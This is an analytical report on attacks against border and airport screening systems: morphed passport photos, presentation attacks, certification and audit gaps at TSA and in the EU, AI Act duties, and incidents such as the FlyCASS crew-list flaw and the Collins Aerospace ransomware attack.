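ISO/IEC 20059, published in August 2025, gives laboratories a common way to measure how dangerous a morphing method is. Its main measure, morphing attack potential, is a table in which the entry in row r and column c is the percentage of morphs that match both people whose faces they combine, in at least r attempts each, on at least c face recognition systems. Suppose 90 of 100 morphs match both people on at least one of two systems with one attempt per person, but only 60 do so on both systems. The second number matters more to an attacker who does not know which system the gate uses.

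The standard also defines a miss rate and a false alarm rate for morph detectors. Laboratories can choose to calculate the miss rate using only morphs that reach a given level of attack potential. This makes sense because catching morphs that no gate would have accepted adds little security.

The standard covers only attacks based on images of faces, irises or fingers. It treats make-up and masks as presentation attacks, which a different standard covers. ISO/IEC also states that the evaluation "is not a security evaluation". A good result would not show a buyer whether someone could alter the gate's software or database. The results also depend on the systems, thresholds and number of attempts that a laboratory chooses, so figures for research software may not apply to a particular gate.

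### Can officers spot a morph?

The largest test of professionals had discouraging results. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) recruited border guards, passport and visa officers, document examiners and other specialists, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. In one experiment, 469 participants compared suspect photographs with trusted pictures from a real border gate. In the other, 410 judged each photograph on its own. Researchers had removed visible flaws from the morphs by hand.

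The professionals missed a sizeable number of morphs and were less accurate than the four detection algorithms in the study. Nearly half of the pairs and two-thirds of the single photographs involved a morph, and the observers knew to look for them. Border officers may never have seen a morph and would probably be less alert, but they can question the traveller and examine the whole passport. The analysis left out people who did not finish, so the results may over-represent more motivated participants.

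Godage and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Robertson and others in which 28 people, who had not been told about morphs, decided whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. They accepted 68% of the morphs that blended two faces equally. Robertson told the May 2026 workshop that explaining morphs to people had improved a similar result by only 10%. Observers would still accept more than half of the morphs, whether he meant 10 percentage points or a relative improvement of 10%. He added that in other studies, people who check faces for a living had done no better than others.

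Robertson would rather select officers for natural talent. Busch describes an online study of 787 people in which super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and recognising faces, detected morphs better than a control group. They make up about 2% of the population, so an authority could not staff every desk with them, but it could test its officers and send difficult cases to those who score best. That seems a better use of the evidence than relying on job titles, especially since a 2018 study cited by Grother and colleagues found that ability varied widely within every professional group.

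### Morphs made with diffusion models

Older morphing methods often leave shadows or blur that people and software can detect. Diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, can avoid these flaws. In *StableMorph* (2025), Kabbani, Raja and colleagues compared their own diffusion method with five others on two public sets of faces, FRLL and FRGC. The table gives average scores from software that rates image quality, where higher is better.

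| Images | Sharpness, FRLL | Overall quality, FRLL | Sharpness, FRGC | Overall quality, FRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 95.7 | 56.6 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| An older geometric method | 39.8 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 62.0 |
| An earlier diffusion method | 75.3 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 68.8 |
| StableMorph | 96.5 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 85.4 |

The new morphs scored higher than the genuine photographs on both measures, so a passport office cannot rely on a quality check to reject them. They were not clearly better than the other methods' morphs at fooling face recognition. With four research matchers set to a false match rate of 0.1%, their attack potential was slightly lower than that of the other methods on the FRLL dataset. On the FRGC dataset, it fell much less than that of the other methods as more systems had to accept the morph.

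These figures measure image quality and matching, not detection rates. At the May 2026 workshop, Raja described diffusion morphs as the hardest to detect. Biometric Update reports a figure of "up to 99.8 percent" for his tests but does not make clear what it measures, so it is of little use for comparison. A single-image detector may not have been trained on the diffusion method used to make a morph, and NIST found the largest drop in performance in that situation. NIST has since added two sets of diffusion morphs to its evaluation, which should give developers a better benchmark.

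Researchers in Slovenia reported that openly available AI models that handle both images and text outperformed widely used single-image morph detectors, according to Biometric Update's *New research shows MLLMs can boost biometric morph attack detection*. Other groups use short videos from gates instead of one live picture, or try to reconstruct the second person's face from the morph. NIST now also evaluates such reconstruction.

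### Masks, screens and injected images

In a presentation attack, an impostor tries to match someone else's photograph, or a person on a watchlist may try to avoid matching their own. Both must get past any software that checks for a real, undisguised face, and the impostor must also match the reference photograph. Testing only one component therefore cannot measure the risk at the gate. As a hypothetical example, if the detection software missed 20% of masks and the matcher accepted half of those, an impostor would succeed 10% of the time.

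In 2023, NIST published a test of 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack, including printed photographs, screens, masks and cosmetics. Grother and colleagues report that many algorithms handled photographs, screens and flexible silicone masks well. Combining several algorithms improved accuracy, and video worked better than a single image. But no algorithm detected every type of attack well, and error rates were high for some types, which NIST did not name.

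The test covered only software that analyses ordinary pictures or video, so a gate with depth or infrared sensors might do better. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs separate tests for remote identity checks, including systems that require the user to perform an action or rely on a phone's hardware. NIST's *IFPC 2025 Conference Presentations and Videos* (2025) lists a talk by DHS and its contractor SAIC on the results. Those tests matter most for applications made on a phone, since a border gate has its own camera and often an officer nearby.

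Supervision helps but does not stop every attack. Grother and colleagues describe a passenger who boarded a plane in Hong Kong disguised as an old man and arrived in Canada without the disguise. Make-up is a particular problem because, as Busch points out, honest travellers wear it too, and a check that a live person is present will not detect it.

Evidence of attacks in daily use comes from Australia, where some travellers use an app on their own phones to apply for permission to enter. *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a 2025 talk by Prince for the Australian Department of Home Affairs, showed applications in which the camera had recorded a screen or a poster instead of a live person. Prince suspected that most came from travel or immigration agents processing visas for clients. More sophisticated attempts came from software that imitates a phone, and some of the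 pictures appeared to be morphs, though the department could not confirm this.

Prince gave no rate of attempts or successes, so his examples show which attacks occur but not how often the app stops them. Injection is a greater concern for remote applications than for gates because applicants control their own phones. At an airport, an attacker would first need access to the gate's camera connection, computer or network, which makes injection there a form of tampering.

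### Taking the photograph or checking it

The most direct defence against morphs is for the passport authority to take the photograph itself. If staff photograph the applicant and send the picture straight to the authority, the applicant cannot submit a morph. Norway and Sweden were already doing this in 2024, and Germany planned to follow in 2025. In the United States, applicants could still supply their own photographs in 2024, according to Grother and colleagues.

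A rough calculation shows how live enrolment compares with detection software. Suppose that 100 people apply for passports with morphs made by unfamiliar software, and that the passport office catches 40, a generous assumption given NIST's results. The other 60 people receive passports, and if a differential detector at the gate catches 72% of them, about 17 still get through on a first crossing. Live enrolment would stop all 100 if the staff are honest and nobody can replace the picture on its way to the authority.

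Live enrolment may require applicants to travel long distances, although certified photographers or secure photo booths can reduce the burden. Ngan and Grother consider unattended capture less trustworthy, and want booths to include presentation attack detection to prevent anyone from holding up a morph on a screen. Passports issued before a country adopts live enrolment also remain in use. If they last ten years and expire evenly, half are still valid five years later. The country also remains exposed to morphs in foreign passports.

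Border authorities therefore need detection software during the transition, and probably for longer. They can also use photographs they have taken themselves. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which Busch expected to start in October 2025, stores a face image and fingerprints for each traveller it registers. If a second person later arrives on the same morphed passport, officers can compare that person with the first traveller's live picture and fingerprints as well as the passport photograph. This would not catch the first person to use the passport, and it makes the security of the stored records more important.

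## Certification tests and government audits

Before airports can use a new type of scanner, a government laboratory has to show that it detects threats. Testing the scanner's computer security is a separate task, and auditors found in 2016 that TSA was not doing it. TSA has since introduced cybersecurity tests. As far as public documents show, neither kind of test covers attacks on the AI model that detects threats.

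### What a US detection certificate covers

TSA's detection standard for each type of machine lists the items the machine must find and sets limits on missed threats and false alarms. For explosives, it also specifies the minimum amount and the chemical and physical make-up, as GAO told Congress in October 2023. These standards are classified. DHS scientists at the Transportation Security Laboratory test each new machine model against them under controlled conditions. If the model passes and meets TSA's other requirements, TSA may try it at selected airports.

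A good average result can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory packs threats in 20 ways, and a machine misses 5% of the threats packed in 19 of those ways and 90% of those packed in the 20th. Its average miss rate is 9.25%, which would satisfy a limit of 10%. A smuggler who discovered the 20th way would get through nine times out of ten. A separate limit for each way of packing would expose this weakness, but the smuggler could still look for a way that the laboratory had not tried.

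An adaptive attacker makes repeated attempts and learns from each result. To imitate one, a laboratory would have to give a skilled team many attempts, tell them which bags set off the alarm, and let them change what they pack. GAO does not mention this kind of testing in its account of certification, but because of secrecy it cannot be ruled out. TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry hidden test items through a checkpoint, but these test staff and procedures as well as the machine.

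Certification offers little protection against a tampered model. The laboratory tests the software the manufacturer supplies, so the result does not apply to a copy that someone alters later. If the supplied software already contains a backdoor, the testers will miss it unless they happen to use the input that triggers it.

### The European test for automated detection

The European Commission (2023) amended the EU's detailed aviation security rules to cover software called automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS). The *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, which the research centre CASRA led for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) in 2024, explains that explosive detection systems classify materials by density and atomic number, while APIDS recognise items such as guns and knives by shape. The EU has three performance standards for APIDS,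 but their details are in an unpublished decision.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates the tests. A manufacturer applies, and ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, which follows a common method. According to an ECAC presentation, a management group then endorses the test report, and ECAC publishes the result if the equipment meets the standard. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe the APIDS method as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for an object detection algorithm.

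Under ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, each country's aviation security authority decides whether to approve equipment that passes the tests, though a pass makes it automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp", a marking for approved equipment. TSA joined the process as an associated authority in June 2025.

By 28 July 2026, two products had met the first of the three APIDS standards, according to the list published by ECAC (2026). One was SeeTrue's software on a Rapiscan CT scanner, and the other was Smiths Detection's software on its own CT scanner. Each result applies only to the listed configuration, which includes the hardware, algorithm version and trays. The manufacturer provides these details. ECAC can accept a change to the configuration if its management group judges that the change does not affect detection, as it did for the Smiths scanner.

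An inspector could use the list to check whether an airport is running the tested version, but a tampered program can display a false version number. ECAC could make the check much stronger by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved file.

The limits of the test matter more now that airports may rely on the software without a second check. Smiths Detection (2026) advertised that its result "clears the way for alarm-only screening" at checkpoints. The EASA study also predicted that APIDS, combined with explosive detection, would make this possible for cabin bags. The vendors CASRA interviewed mostly reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, with average false alarm rates below 5%. CASRA treats these as rough estimates because the vendors used different sets of items.

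ECAC's public account does not mention testers who adapt their methods or altered models. The EASA study quotes a 2023 Commission working document that says automated detection should not introduce new vulnerabilities. This aim is sensible, but the quoted text does not describe a test for it.

### TSA's cyber tests

In 2023, Colón described three cyber tests of screening equipment. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers use automated tools and manual methods to look for weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, they run a set of attack scenarios to see whether the machine can keep screening. A security controls assessment compares the system with the US government's catalogue of security controls and helps TSA decide whether to authorise its use.

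"Adversarial" here refers to people attacking the computer, not to objects designed to fool a neural network, such as those in X-Adv. The test also depends on what TSA means by keeping screening operations going. If testers check only that the machine still produces images and decisions, a machine that wrongly clears every bag could pass. To catch this, they would need to send test threats through the machine during the attack, and Colón's slides do not say whether they do.

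The slides also set out a scale of cyber resilience ratings, on which a higher number means lower risk.

| Rating | Cyber risk | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | Failed physical security requirements, supply chain risks, or unauthorised software or hardware |
| 1 | Unknown | Cannot use technology that restricts data; no approved maintenance procedures |
| 2 | Critical | Can use such technology; has approved maintenance procedures |
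| 3 | High | No unacceptable findings at this level or above, but no improvement plan |
| 4 | Moderate | No unacceptable findings at this level or above, and an accepted improvement plan |
| 5 | Low | No unacceptable findings at the highest level |

Only a rating of 0 means "do not use", so the scale seems to allow a machine with a critical cyber risk into service, perhaps with conditions not listed in the slides. Colón presented the scale as a concept. TSA does not appear to have published a later version or the rating of any machine, so other buyers cannot use the ratings to compare products.

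Colón warned that test results are typically obsolete within a few months, if not weeks. He also listed as unsolved the question of which changes to a machine require a new certification. A security patch could change the configuration that the laboratory tested, so TSA must choose between delaying the patch and running software that the certificate may not cover. Colón recommended using a test facility to check how patched machines work, which is a reasonable compromise if the facility also checks how well they detect threats.

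### The network that TSA had to disconnect

TSA's Security Technology Integrated Program (STIP) was designed to connect screening machines to central servers so that TSA could collect data, maintain machines remotely, and quickly send out new software and settings when a threat emerged. A 2016 audit by the DHS inspector general, *IT Management Challenges Continue in TSA's Security Technology Integrated Program*, explains why TSA had to take equipment off that network. The audit's summary refers to disconnected screening machines, but its main text refers to disconnected servers.

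In August and September 2015, the auditors watched TSA staff scan 74 servers at two data centres and Orlando's airport. The scans found 12,282 high-severity vulnerabilities on 71 of the servers, an average of 173 each. Scanning tools count a missing patch once for every server that lacks it, so there were probably far fewer distinct flaws. About three-quarters of the total involved two applications, whose names are redacted in the published version, and one of the other vulnerabilities dated from 1999.

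TSA staff told the auditors that system owners had refused to install patches for fear of slowing their systems. TSA had not classified the equipment as information technology, so it had not written security requirements into its contracts. It had also not ensured that its own staff would have administrator access to the servers at airports.

Two sites tested equipment before installation, but neither tested its security controls. A laboratory in Atlantic City tested screening machines one at a time, although some would later join airport networks. A facility near Washington tested whether servers and networks worked.

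These findings are strong evidence of poor maintenance. The auditors examined servers but did not try to break in or change a scanner's output, so it is unknown whether an intruder could have used a server to affect screening decisions. The risk was still serious because STIP was designed to change software and settings on many machines at once.

Disconnecting the equipment protected it from remote attacks but also made it slower to update. By 2023, Colón argued that it was "no longer viable" to leave operational equipment disconnected. If TSA reconnects its machines, the security of the central servers will affect every airport they serve.

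TSA agreed with all 11 of the audit's recommendations. The inspector general classed ten as "resolved and open", meaning the two sides had agreed on a plan but TSA had not finished the work. The remaining one was still unresolved. In December 2016, DHS OIG's *Summary Report on Audits of Security Controls for TSA Information Technology Systems* reviewed ten earlier reports on nine airports. Most of their recommendations were closed, but STIP's security requirements were not settled, and TSA said they would take time, money and contract changes. The summary also recommended that TSA assess the risk of having no backup data link at airports and plan regular security reviews nationwide.

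### CT scanners that TSA upgraded before an independent test

TSA began installing 300 checkpoint CT scanners in December 2019. They screened an average of 170 items an hour, below the required 200, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* (2021). The older X-ray machines could handle about 354 an hour. TSA accepted the slower speed in return for better detection. That choice was defensible, but DHS expected airports to use the new scanners at quiet times or alongside the old ones.

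The software finding matters more for cyber risk. In July 2020, TSA asked to activate a new detection algorithm on the scanners, and DHS approved the request without documenting the decision in a memorandum. DHS's rules called for its test office to assess the upgrade first, but the office had not.

DHS disputed the criticism. It said the scanners had arrived running the latest approved algorithm, with a more advanced one already installed, and that a TSA evaluation supported the switch. The inspector general replied that the rules still required an independent assessment. The test office assessed candidate CT machines in July 2021, a year after the switch, but the recommendation to assess the upgrade remained unresolved that September.

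TSA was able to change the detection software on hundreds of scanners before anyone outside the agency had tested it. Nobody alleged that the new algorithm was faulty or malicious, but a corrupted update could reach scanners the same way. An independent test would probably catch an update that badly damaged detection.

The audit also lists the main performance requirements for these scanners, which covered detection, safety, availability and speed. Only the requirements for the next purchasing programme included cybersecurity. Under that programme, a scanner had to restrict users, "95 percent of the time", to the functions their role allowed. This kind of target suits random faults better than attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If the control failed at random in 5% of attempts, an intruder who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20).

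DHS OIG made three recommendations, and none was closed when it published the audit. DHS had agreed on plans for two of them, both about its purchasing rules.

### One unnamed system in 2023

In August 2023, DHS OIG (2023) reported security deficiencies in 8 of the 10 controls it tested on a TSA "high value asset", a government term for an especially important information system. The inspector general concluded that TSA had not effectively protected the system's sensitive information, and made 12 recommendations.

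The public summary does not name the system. It could be a passenger database with no connection to scanners, so the finding is weak evidence about screening equipment. The finding does show that TSA still had trouble with security controls on an important system seven years after the STIP audit. The auditors selected only one system, so the result cannot be applied to the agency's others.

### Detection that gets worse after installation

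A scanner can lose accuracy without any attack. GAO told Congress that DHS tested samples of installed explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016 and found that some no longer met detection requirements. TSA officials blamed inadequate maintenance and said they had since introduced better controls.

Daily calibration would not necessarily reveal that a scanner has become worse at detecting explosives. To calibrate a checked-bag scanner, an officer runs a test kit containing items of different densities through it and checks that they appear correctly on the screen. TSA told GAO that it could not test scanners with live explosives in airports or easily move large machines to a laboratory.

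In 2019, GAO recommended that TSA develop and implement a process to check how well screening equipment detects threats after installation. In April 2020, TSA adopted a policy that requires a first review within 6 to 12 months of a technology entering operation and periodic reviews afterwards. By October 2023, GAO considered the recommendation to develop a process partly addressed because the rules for the periodic reviews were still vague. TSA planned to tighten those rules by the end of that year. It had also begun carrying out reviews, using a national standard for CT image quality to test its checked-bag scanners without explosives.

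An image quality test is a good way to find worn parts and might expose tampering with image reconstruction. It would not reveal that someone had raised the alarm threshold or replaced the detection model, because the image could still be perfect. To find those changes, TSA would need to check the installed software or test whether the scanner alarms correctly on realistic items.

### The 2026 review of TSA's cyber strategy

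GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) compares TSA with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and runs air traffic control. GAO found that the FAA had defined who was responsible for its cybersecurity goals but TSA had not. TSA's Cybersecurity Roadmap dated from 2018 and no longer matched its parent department's strategy. The roadmap also did not define TSA's role in overseeing the security programmes of airports and airlines.

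GAO recommended that TSA update the roadmap and define these responsibilities, and it made four recommendations to the FAA. The departments in charge of both agencies agreed. However, DHS said it would first align its own strategy with the President's, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The review examined management and did not test screening equipment. Its finding still matters for scanners because a flaw may involve a manufacturer, an airport and several TSA offices, and someone has to be responsible for fixing it.

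The table shows the agencies' progress on the recommendations as of the dates given. TSA may have completed more of the older ones since then.

| Audit | Recommendations | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| STIP network, May 2016 | 11 | None closed in May 2016; STIP security still unsettled that December |
| Airport IT summary, December 2016 | 2 new | Both open; most from earlier airport audits closed |
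| GAO reports on detection (2019) and passenger screening (2022) | 9 | 2 closed and 7 open in October 2023 |
| CT scanners, September 2021 | 3 | All open in September 2021 |
| Unnamed system, August 2023 | 12 | Not given in the public summary |
| GAO cybersecurity review, July 2026 | 5, including 1 for TSA | Agencies agreed in July 2026; TSA's update still to come |

GAO closed its two recommendations on how TSA develops its detection standards and documents its decisions, but not the two on detection after installation.

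### Legal duties in the United States and the EU

TSA's scanners fall under the US law on federal information security, so they need the controls assessment that Colón described. Airports and airlines have separate duties. In March 2023, TSA ordered certain operators to separate their critical operational networks from other systems, control access, monitor for intrusions and install patches. These measures can stop an attacker from moving through an airport's network to other equipment, but they do not test a detection model's behavior. CSC 2.0's *Turbulence Ahead* (2025), a think-tank review of US aviation cybersecurity, lists inefficient regulatory oversight among the sector's shortcomings.

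In the EU, national authorities must ensure that airports, airlines and other organisations with security duties identify their critical computer systems and data and protect them from cyber threats. The European Commission (2019) added this duty to the aviation security rules, and it took effect on 31 December 2021. A separate set of information security rules, Part-IS, applies to organisations such as airlines, maintenance companies and air navigation services. According to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, Part-IS took effect in October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation. It mainly covers flight safety, so it is less relevant to whether a scanner detects weapons.

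The EU's AI Act addresses the attacks in the earlier sections more directly. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. Whether these requirements apply to a border or airport system depends on what the system does.

Systems that identify people at borders are on the Act's high-risk list. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The list excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, and it also excludes the verification of travel documents. The high-risk duties therefore probably apply to a system that searches a gallery to identify a traveller, but not to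 a gate that compares one face with one passport photograph. Morphed passports mainly threaten gates of this kind.

The Act applies its high-risk requirements to aviation security equipment only indirectly, through a clause it added to the EU's main aviation security law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008). The clause requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes technical specifications and approval procedures for security equipment that uses AI. The amended date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in another group of regulated products, so it is not a deadline for airport scanners.

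This clause places a duty on the Commission, not on manufacturers or airports. It sets no date for new rules and leaves the Commission considerable freedom. The public rules on APIDS date from 2023, before the AI Act became law. Revising those rules would be the obvious opportunity to require tests against evasion and poisoning, and to make manufacturers show how they protect their training data.

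### Restrictions on suppliers

A certificate means less if a buyer cannot trust the company that maintains the machine. Besides the maintenance risks described earlier, the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026) identifies heavy reliance on non-EU suppliers, according to the European Commission's summary. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a law on the security of technology supply chains, supported by its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

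The best-known dispute over a supplier concerns Nuctech, a Chinese scanner manufacturer with links to the state. In 2021, Lithuania blocked the company from supplying baggage scanners to the country's airports on national security grounds. Critics fear that the Chinese government could make Nuctech hand over data or misuse its access to machines, because of the company's ownership and a Chinese law that requires organisations to assist the intelligence services.

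Other actions against Nuctech are weaker evidence of a cyber risk. The United States restricted exports to the company in December 2020 because, it said, the company's lower-performing equipment undermined efforts to stop nuclear smuggling. EU officials searched Nuctech's offices in the Netherlands and Poland in 2024 as part of an inquiry into subsidies.

Nuctech has rejected the security allegations. It told the Associated Press in 2022 that its European business followed local laws and that customers decided what happened to their data. That answer is relevant to the concern about spying but does not settle the one about tampering, because a technician who can update a scanner may be able to change its software regardless of who controls the images.

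No government appears to have published evidence of a hidden function in a Nuctech airport scanner. A government could reasonably restrict a supplier without such evidence, since backdoors are hard to find and the harm could be serious. But excluding one company does not fix ordinary flaws in other companies' machines, such as the fixed passwords in Morpho's trace detector. It also makes airports more dependent on the few remaining manufacturers. A restriction would work better if those manufacturers also had to let independent experts examine their software and accept limits on remote access.

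### What redaction and sampling hide

Some secrecy about screening equipment is justified, because details of an unpatched flaw or an exact detection limit could help an attacker. But TSA has also hidden information with little obvious security value, according to John Roth, the inspector general who signed both 2016 audits. In the December report, he protested that TSA had blacked out details that earlier audits had already published. For example, TSA hid the fact that it was not scanning STIP servers at three airports but left the same fact visible for three others.

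Roth wrote that "none of these redactions will make us safer" and accused TSA of abusing its power to withhold sensitive information. His examples support the charge of inconsistency but do not prove that all of TSA's redactions were unjustified, and outsiders cannot judge the rest without seeing the redacted text.

Redaction makes it harder to connect an audit finding with a risk at the checkpoint. In the 2023 audit, readers cannot tell whether the unnamed system was related to screening. In the STIP audit, they cannot see which two applications caused most of the vulnerabilities. TSA could give auditors the technical details in confidence and publish the type of system, the seriousness of the problem, and whether it had been fixed.

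EU inspection reports are classified by law, so the public sees only a yearly summary. The Commission reports that compliance during its inspections has stayed at about 80% since 2010, and lists screening and cybersecurity among the areas that need improvement. Readers cannot tell from this figure whether a typical failure is a missing document or a scanner that anyone can tamper with.

Auditors also inspect only a small share of airports. The US summary covered nine of the roughly 440 airports under federal security rules. All nine were major airports, so they may not be typical of small ones. The European Commission aims to inspect at least 15% of EU airports every five years, including the largest in each country, and carried out 12 initial airport inspections in 2025.

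Samples of this size can reveal common problems but easily miss rare ones. If 5% of airports had a tampered scanner and the Commission chose 12 airports at random, it would have a 46% chance of visiting at least one of them (1 − 0.95^12). The inspectors would still have to pick out the right machine and compare its software with a trusted copy.

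## Cyber incidents at airports and borders

Audits and experiments find weaknesses that someone could exploit, but few of the public incidents so far have involved detection software. Most closed check-in desks or passport gates, or exposed customers' data. The most serious incident for screening involved a list of airline staff rather than a scanner.

The table sorts the main cases by what failed. In an authorisation failure, a system grants access to someone who should not have it. An availability failure stops or slows a system. In a confidentiality failure, an outsider obtains data.

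| Incident | What failed | Cause | Effect on screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crew list (FlyCASS), 2024 | Authorisation | Website flaw that researchers found | A fictitious employee had approval to skip it |
| UK border gates, 2024 | Availability | Network fault | Face-matching gates closed for about four hours |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Availability | Faulty software update | Airlines' own systems suffered most |
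| Collins Aerospace check-in software, 2025 | Availability | Ransomware attack | None reported |
| EU Entry/Exit System, 2026 | Availability | Heavy traffic, too few staff, technical trouble | Officers let some travellers in without taking biometrics |
| US border images, 2019 | Confidentiality | Attack on a subcontractor | None reported |
| Manchester Airports Group, 2026 | Confidentiality | Attack on a customer database | None, according to the company |

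### Has anyone beaten a screening model in daily use?

Travellers using passports with morphed photos have fooled the face matching at working border gates and passed through. There appears to be no public case of a similar attack on the software that detects weapons and explosives in bags or under clothing. The published attacks on that software took place in laboratories.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded, because successful attacks may not come to light. Passengers notice an outage within minutes, and data thieves often publish what they took, but someone who gets a knife past a detector has no reason to disclose it. Even if police later found the knife beyond the checkpoint, they would probably attribute it to an ordinary miss, since detectors and screeners overlook some weapons even without an attack. To tell the difference, an investigator would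 need the stored scan and the version of the software that examined it.

Governments also withhold information as a matter of policy. After the UK's passport gates failed nationwide in May 2023, the Home Office declined to tell Parliament why, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2023). It said it never commented on operational issues at the border "for reasons of law enforcement". The ICO (2024), the UK's information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could refuse a freedom of information request about the same failure. After another failure in May 2024, a member of parliament asked for the investigation report, and the department gave much the same answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2024). Since the department will not explain an outage that thousands of travellers saw, it is unlikely to disclose that someone deceived a gate without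 travellers noticing.

Suppose that staff recognise one in five successful attacks on detection software, and that the authorities make half of those public. Each attack then has a 10% chance of becoming known. If there had been 10 attacks, the chance that none became public would be 35% (0.9^10). With 50 attacks, it would be about 0.5%. On these invented figures, the lack of public reports is good evidence that such attacks are not common, but poor evidence that there have been none.

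### A fictitious employee on the crew list

TSA's Known Crewmember programme let pilots and flight attendants skip security screening, even on personal trips within the United States. A crew member went to a special lane, showed identification, and either presented a barcode or gave an airline and employee number. A TSA officer used a laptop to check with the airline whether the person still worked there. If so, the crew member could enter the sterile area. A related system, the Cockpit Access Security System (CASS), checked whether an off-duty pilot was allowed to ride in a spare cockpit seat.

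Both systems depended on checking that an airline employed the person, because airline crew members have passed a background check. ARINC, a subsidiary of Collins Aerospace, ran a central hub that sent each query to the right airline and returned the answer. Seventy-seven airlines took part. The larger ones had probably built their own systems to answer queries, but some small airlines used a website called FlyCASS, which appeared to be the work of one person.

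In April 2024, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found an SQL injection flaw in the FlyCASS login page, which they describe in *Bypassing airport security via SQL injection* on Carroll's website, ian.sh. A website with this kind of flaw inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type something that changes the command. Developers have known for decades how to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as instructions.

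Carroll and Curry used the flaw to gain administrator access for one airline. FlyCASS let administrators add staff without further approval, so they created an employee named "Test TestOnly", uploaded a test photograph, and authorised the employee for both Known Crewmember and CASS. The site's query feature then showed approval for both. They report no attempt to use the false identity at an airport.

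Carroll and Curry went to the authorities first because they did not want to alarm the one person who appeared to run the site. According to their timeline, they told ARINC and the FAA on 23 April 2024 and DHS on 24 April, although the main text of their account gives 23 April for DHS too. On 25 April, DHS's chief information security officer confirmed that the department was working on the problem. On 7 May, the same office confirmed that FlyCASS was no longer connected to either system. The researchers wrote again on 17 May and 4 June about TSA's public statements, but got no reply.

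TSA had said that nobody could use the flaw to get through a checkpoint, because it vets new members before issuing them a barcode. The researchers replied that a crew member did not need a barcode, since an officer could type in an employee number instead. They say TSA then deleted the part of its website that mentioned this option, although the officers' software still allowed it. They also pointed out that an intruder could have edited an existing crew member's record, which would probably have avoided the vetting of new members.

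In a fuller statement to TechSpot in September 2024, TSA acknowledged that testing had put an unverified name on the list, but said that the supplier fixed the flaw immediately and that no government systems were compromised. TSA added that it "does not solely rely on this database" and has other procedures to verify crew.

The researchers rebutted the argument about barcodes, but they did not show that an impostor would have reached the sterile area. An officer would still have asked for identification, so the impostor would have needed documents good enough to pass. TSA has not said what its other procedures were or whether it tested them against a false entry. Its statement that there were "no transportation security impacts" covers only the researchers' activities. TSA could have looked for earlier misuse by comparing every FlyCASS entry with the airlines' personnel records, but it does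 not appear to have published such a review.

Public discussion of the case did not need the attack details. Schneier (2024) left them out of *SQL Injection Attack on Airport Security*, which reproduced much of the researchers' account, and the danger is just as clear.

### Why a better detector would not have helped

A person on the crew list never reached a scanner, so the quality of the scanner's software made no difference. Let m be the checkpoint's miss rate, and b the share of armed attackers who find a way around screening altogether. The share who reach the sterile area with a weapon is

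b + (1 − b)·m

If a detector misses 10% of the threats it screens and none bypass it, 10% get through. If 5% bypass it, 14.5% get through. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% would lower that to about 6%, but even a perfect detector could not bring it below 5%. An attacker who can add a name to the list of people exempt from screening and pass the identity check bypasses the detector entirely, so its accuracy makes no difference.

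Three defences would work even if an intruder found another way into the website. A second person at the airline could approve each new entry, the airline could compare the list with its payroll every night, and the central hub could flag unusual changes, such as a sudden group of new employees at a small airline. TSA could also have required a security test of every system that answered its queries. Without such tests, an intruder could pick the weakest system, because an approval from a small airline opened the same lane as an approval from a large one.

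The screening of ordinary passengers also depends on records. A false entry in Secure Flight, TSA's prescreening system, could send someone through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. No public case of this appears to exist.

### The ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace

On 19 September 2025, ransomware hit MUSE, software from Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks, boarding gates and baggage systems. Ransomware locks up data until the victim pays. RTX, Collins's parent company, told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that customers had switched to back-up or manual processes and that some flights were late or cancelled.

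The effects varied widely between airports. Heathrow kept the vast majority of its flights running, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attack that downed airport systems confirmed as ransomware*. Brussels checked passengers in on iPads and laptops, and cancelled 60 of about 550 flights on Monday 22 September. Dublin reported "minimal impact". Berlin was also handling marathon crowds, and one passenger described handwritten boarding passes, according to Air Freight News. Two-thirds of Berlin's flights were late that Monday, according to Logan's *Two-thirds of flights still delayed at Berlin Airport after cyberattack*.

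Berlin's central system came back on 5 October, 16 days after the attack. The airport's own specialists ran security tests that weekend and planned to reconnect the airlines gradually from the next day, according to GNA's *Berlin airport systems fixed after cyberattack two weeks ago* (2025). The UK's National Crime Agency arrested a man in his forties on suspicion of computer misuse and released him on conditional bail. No outcome appears to be public.

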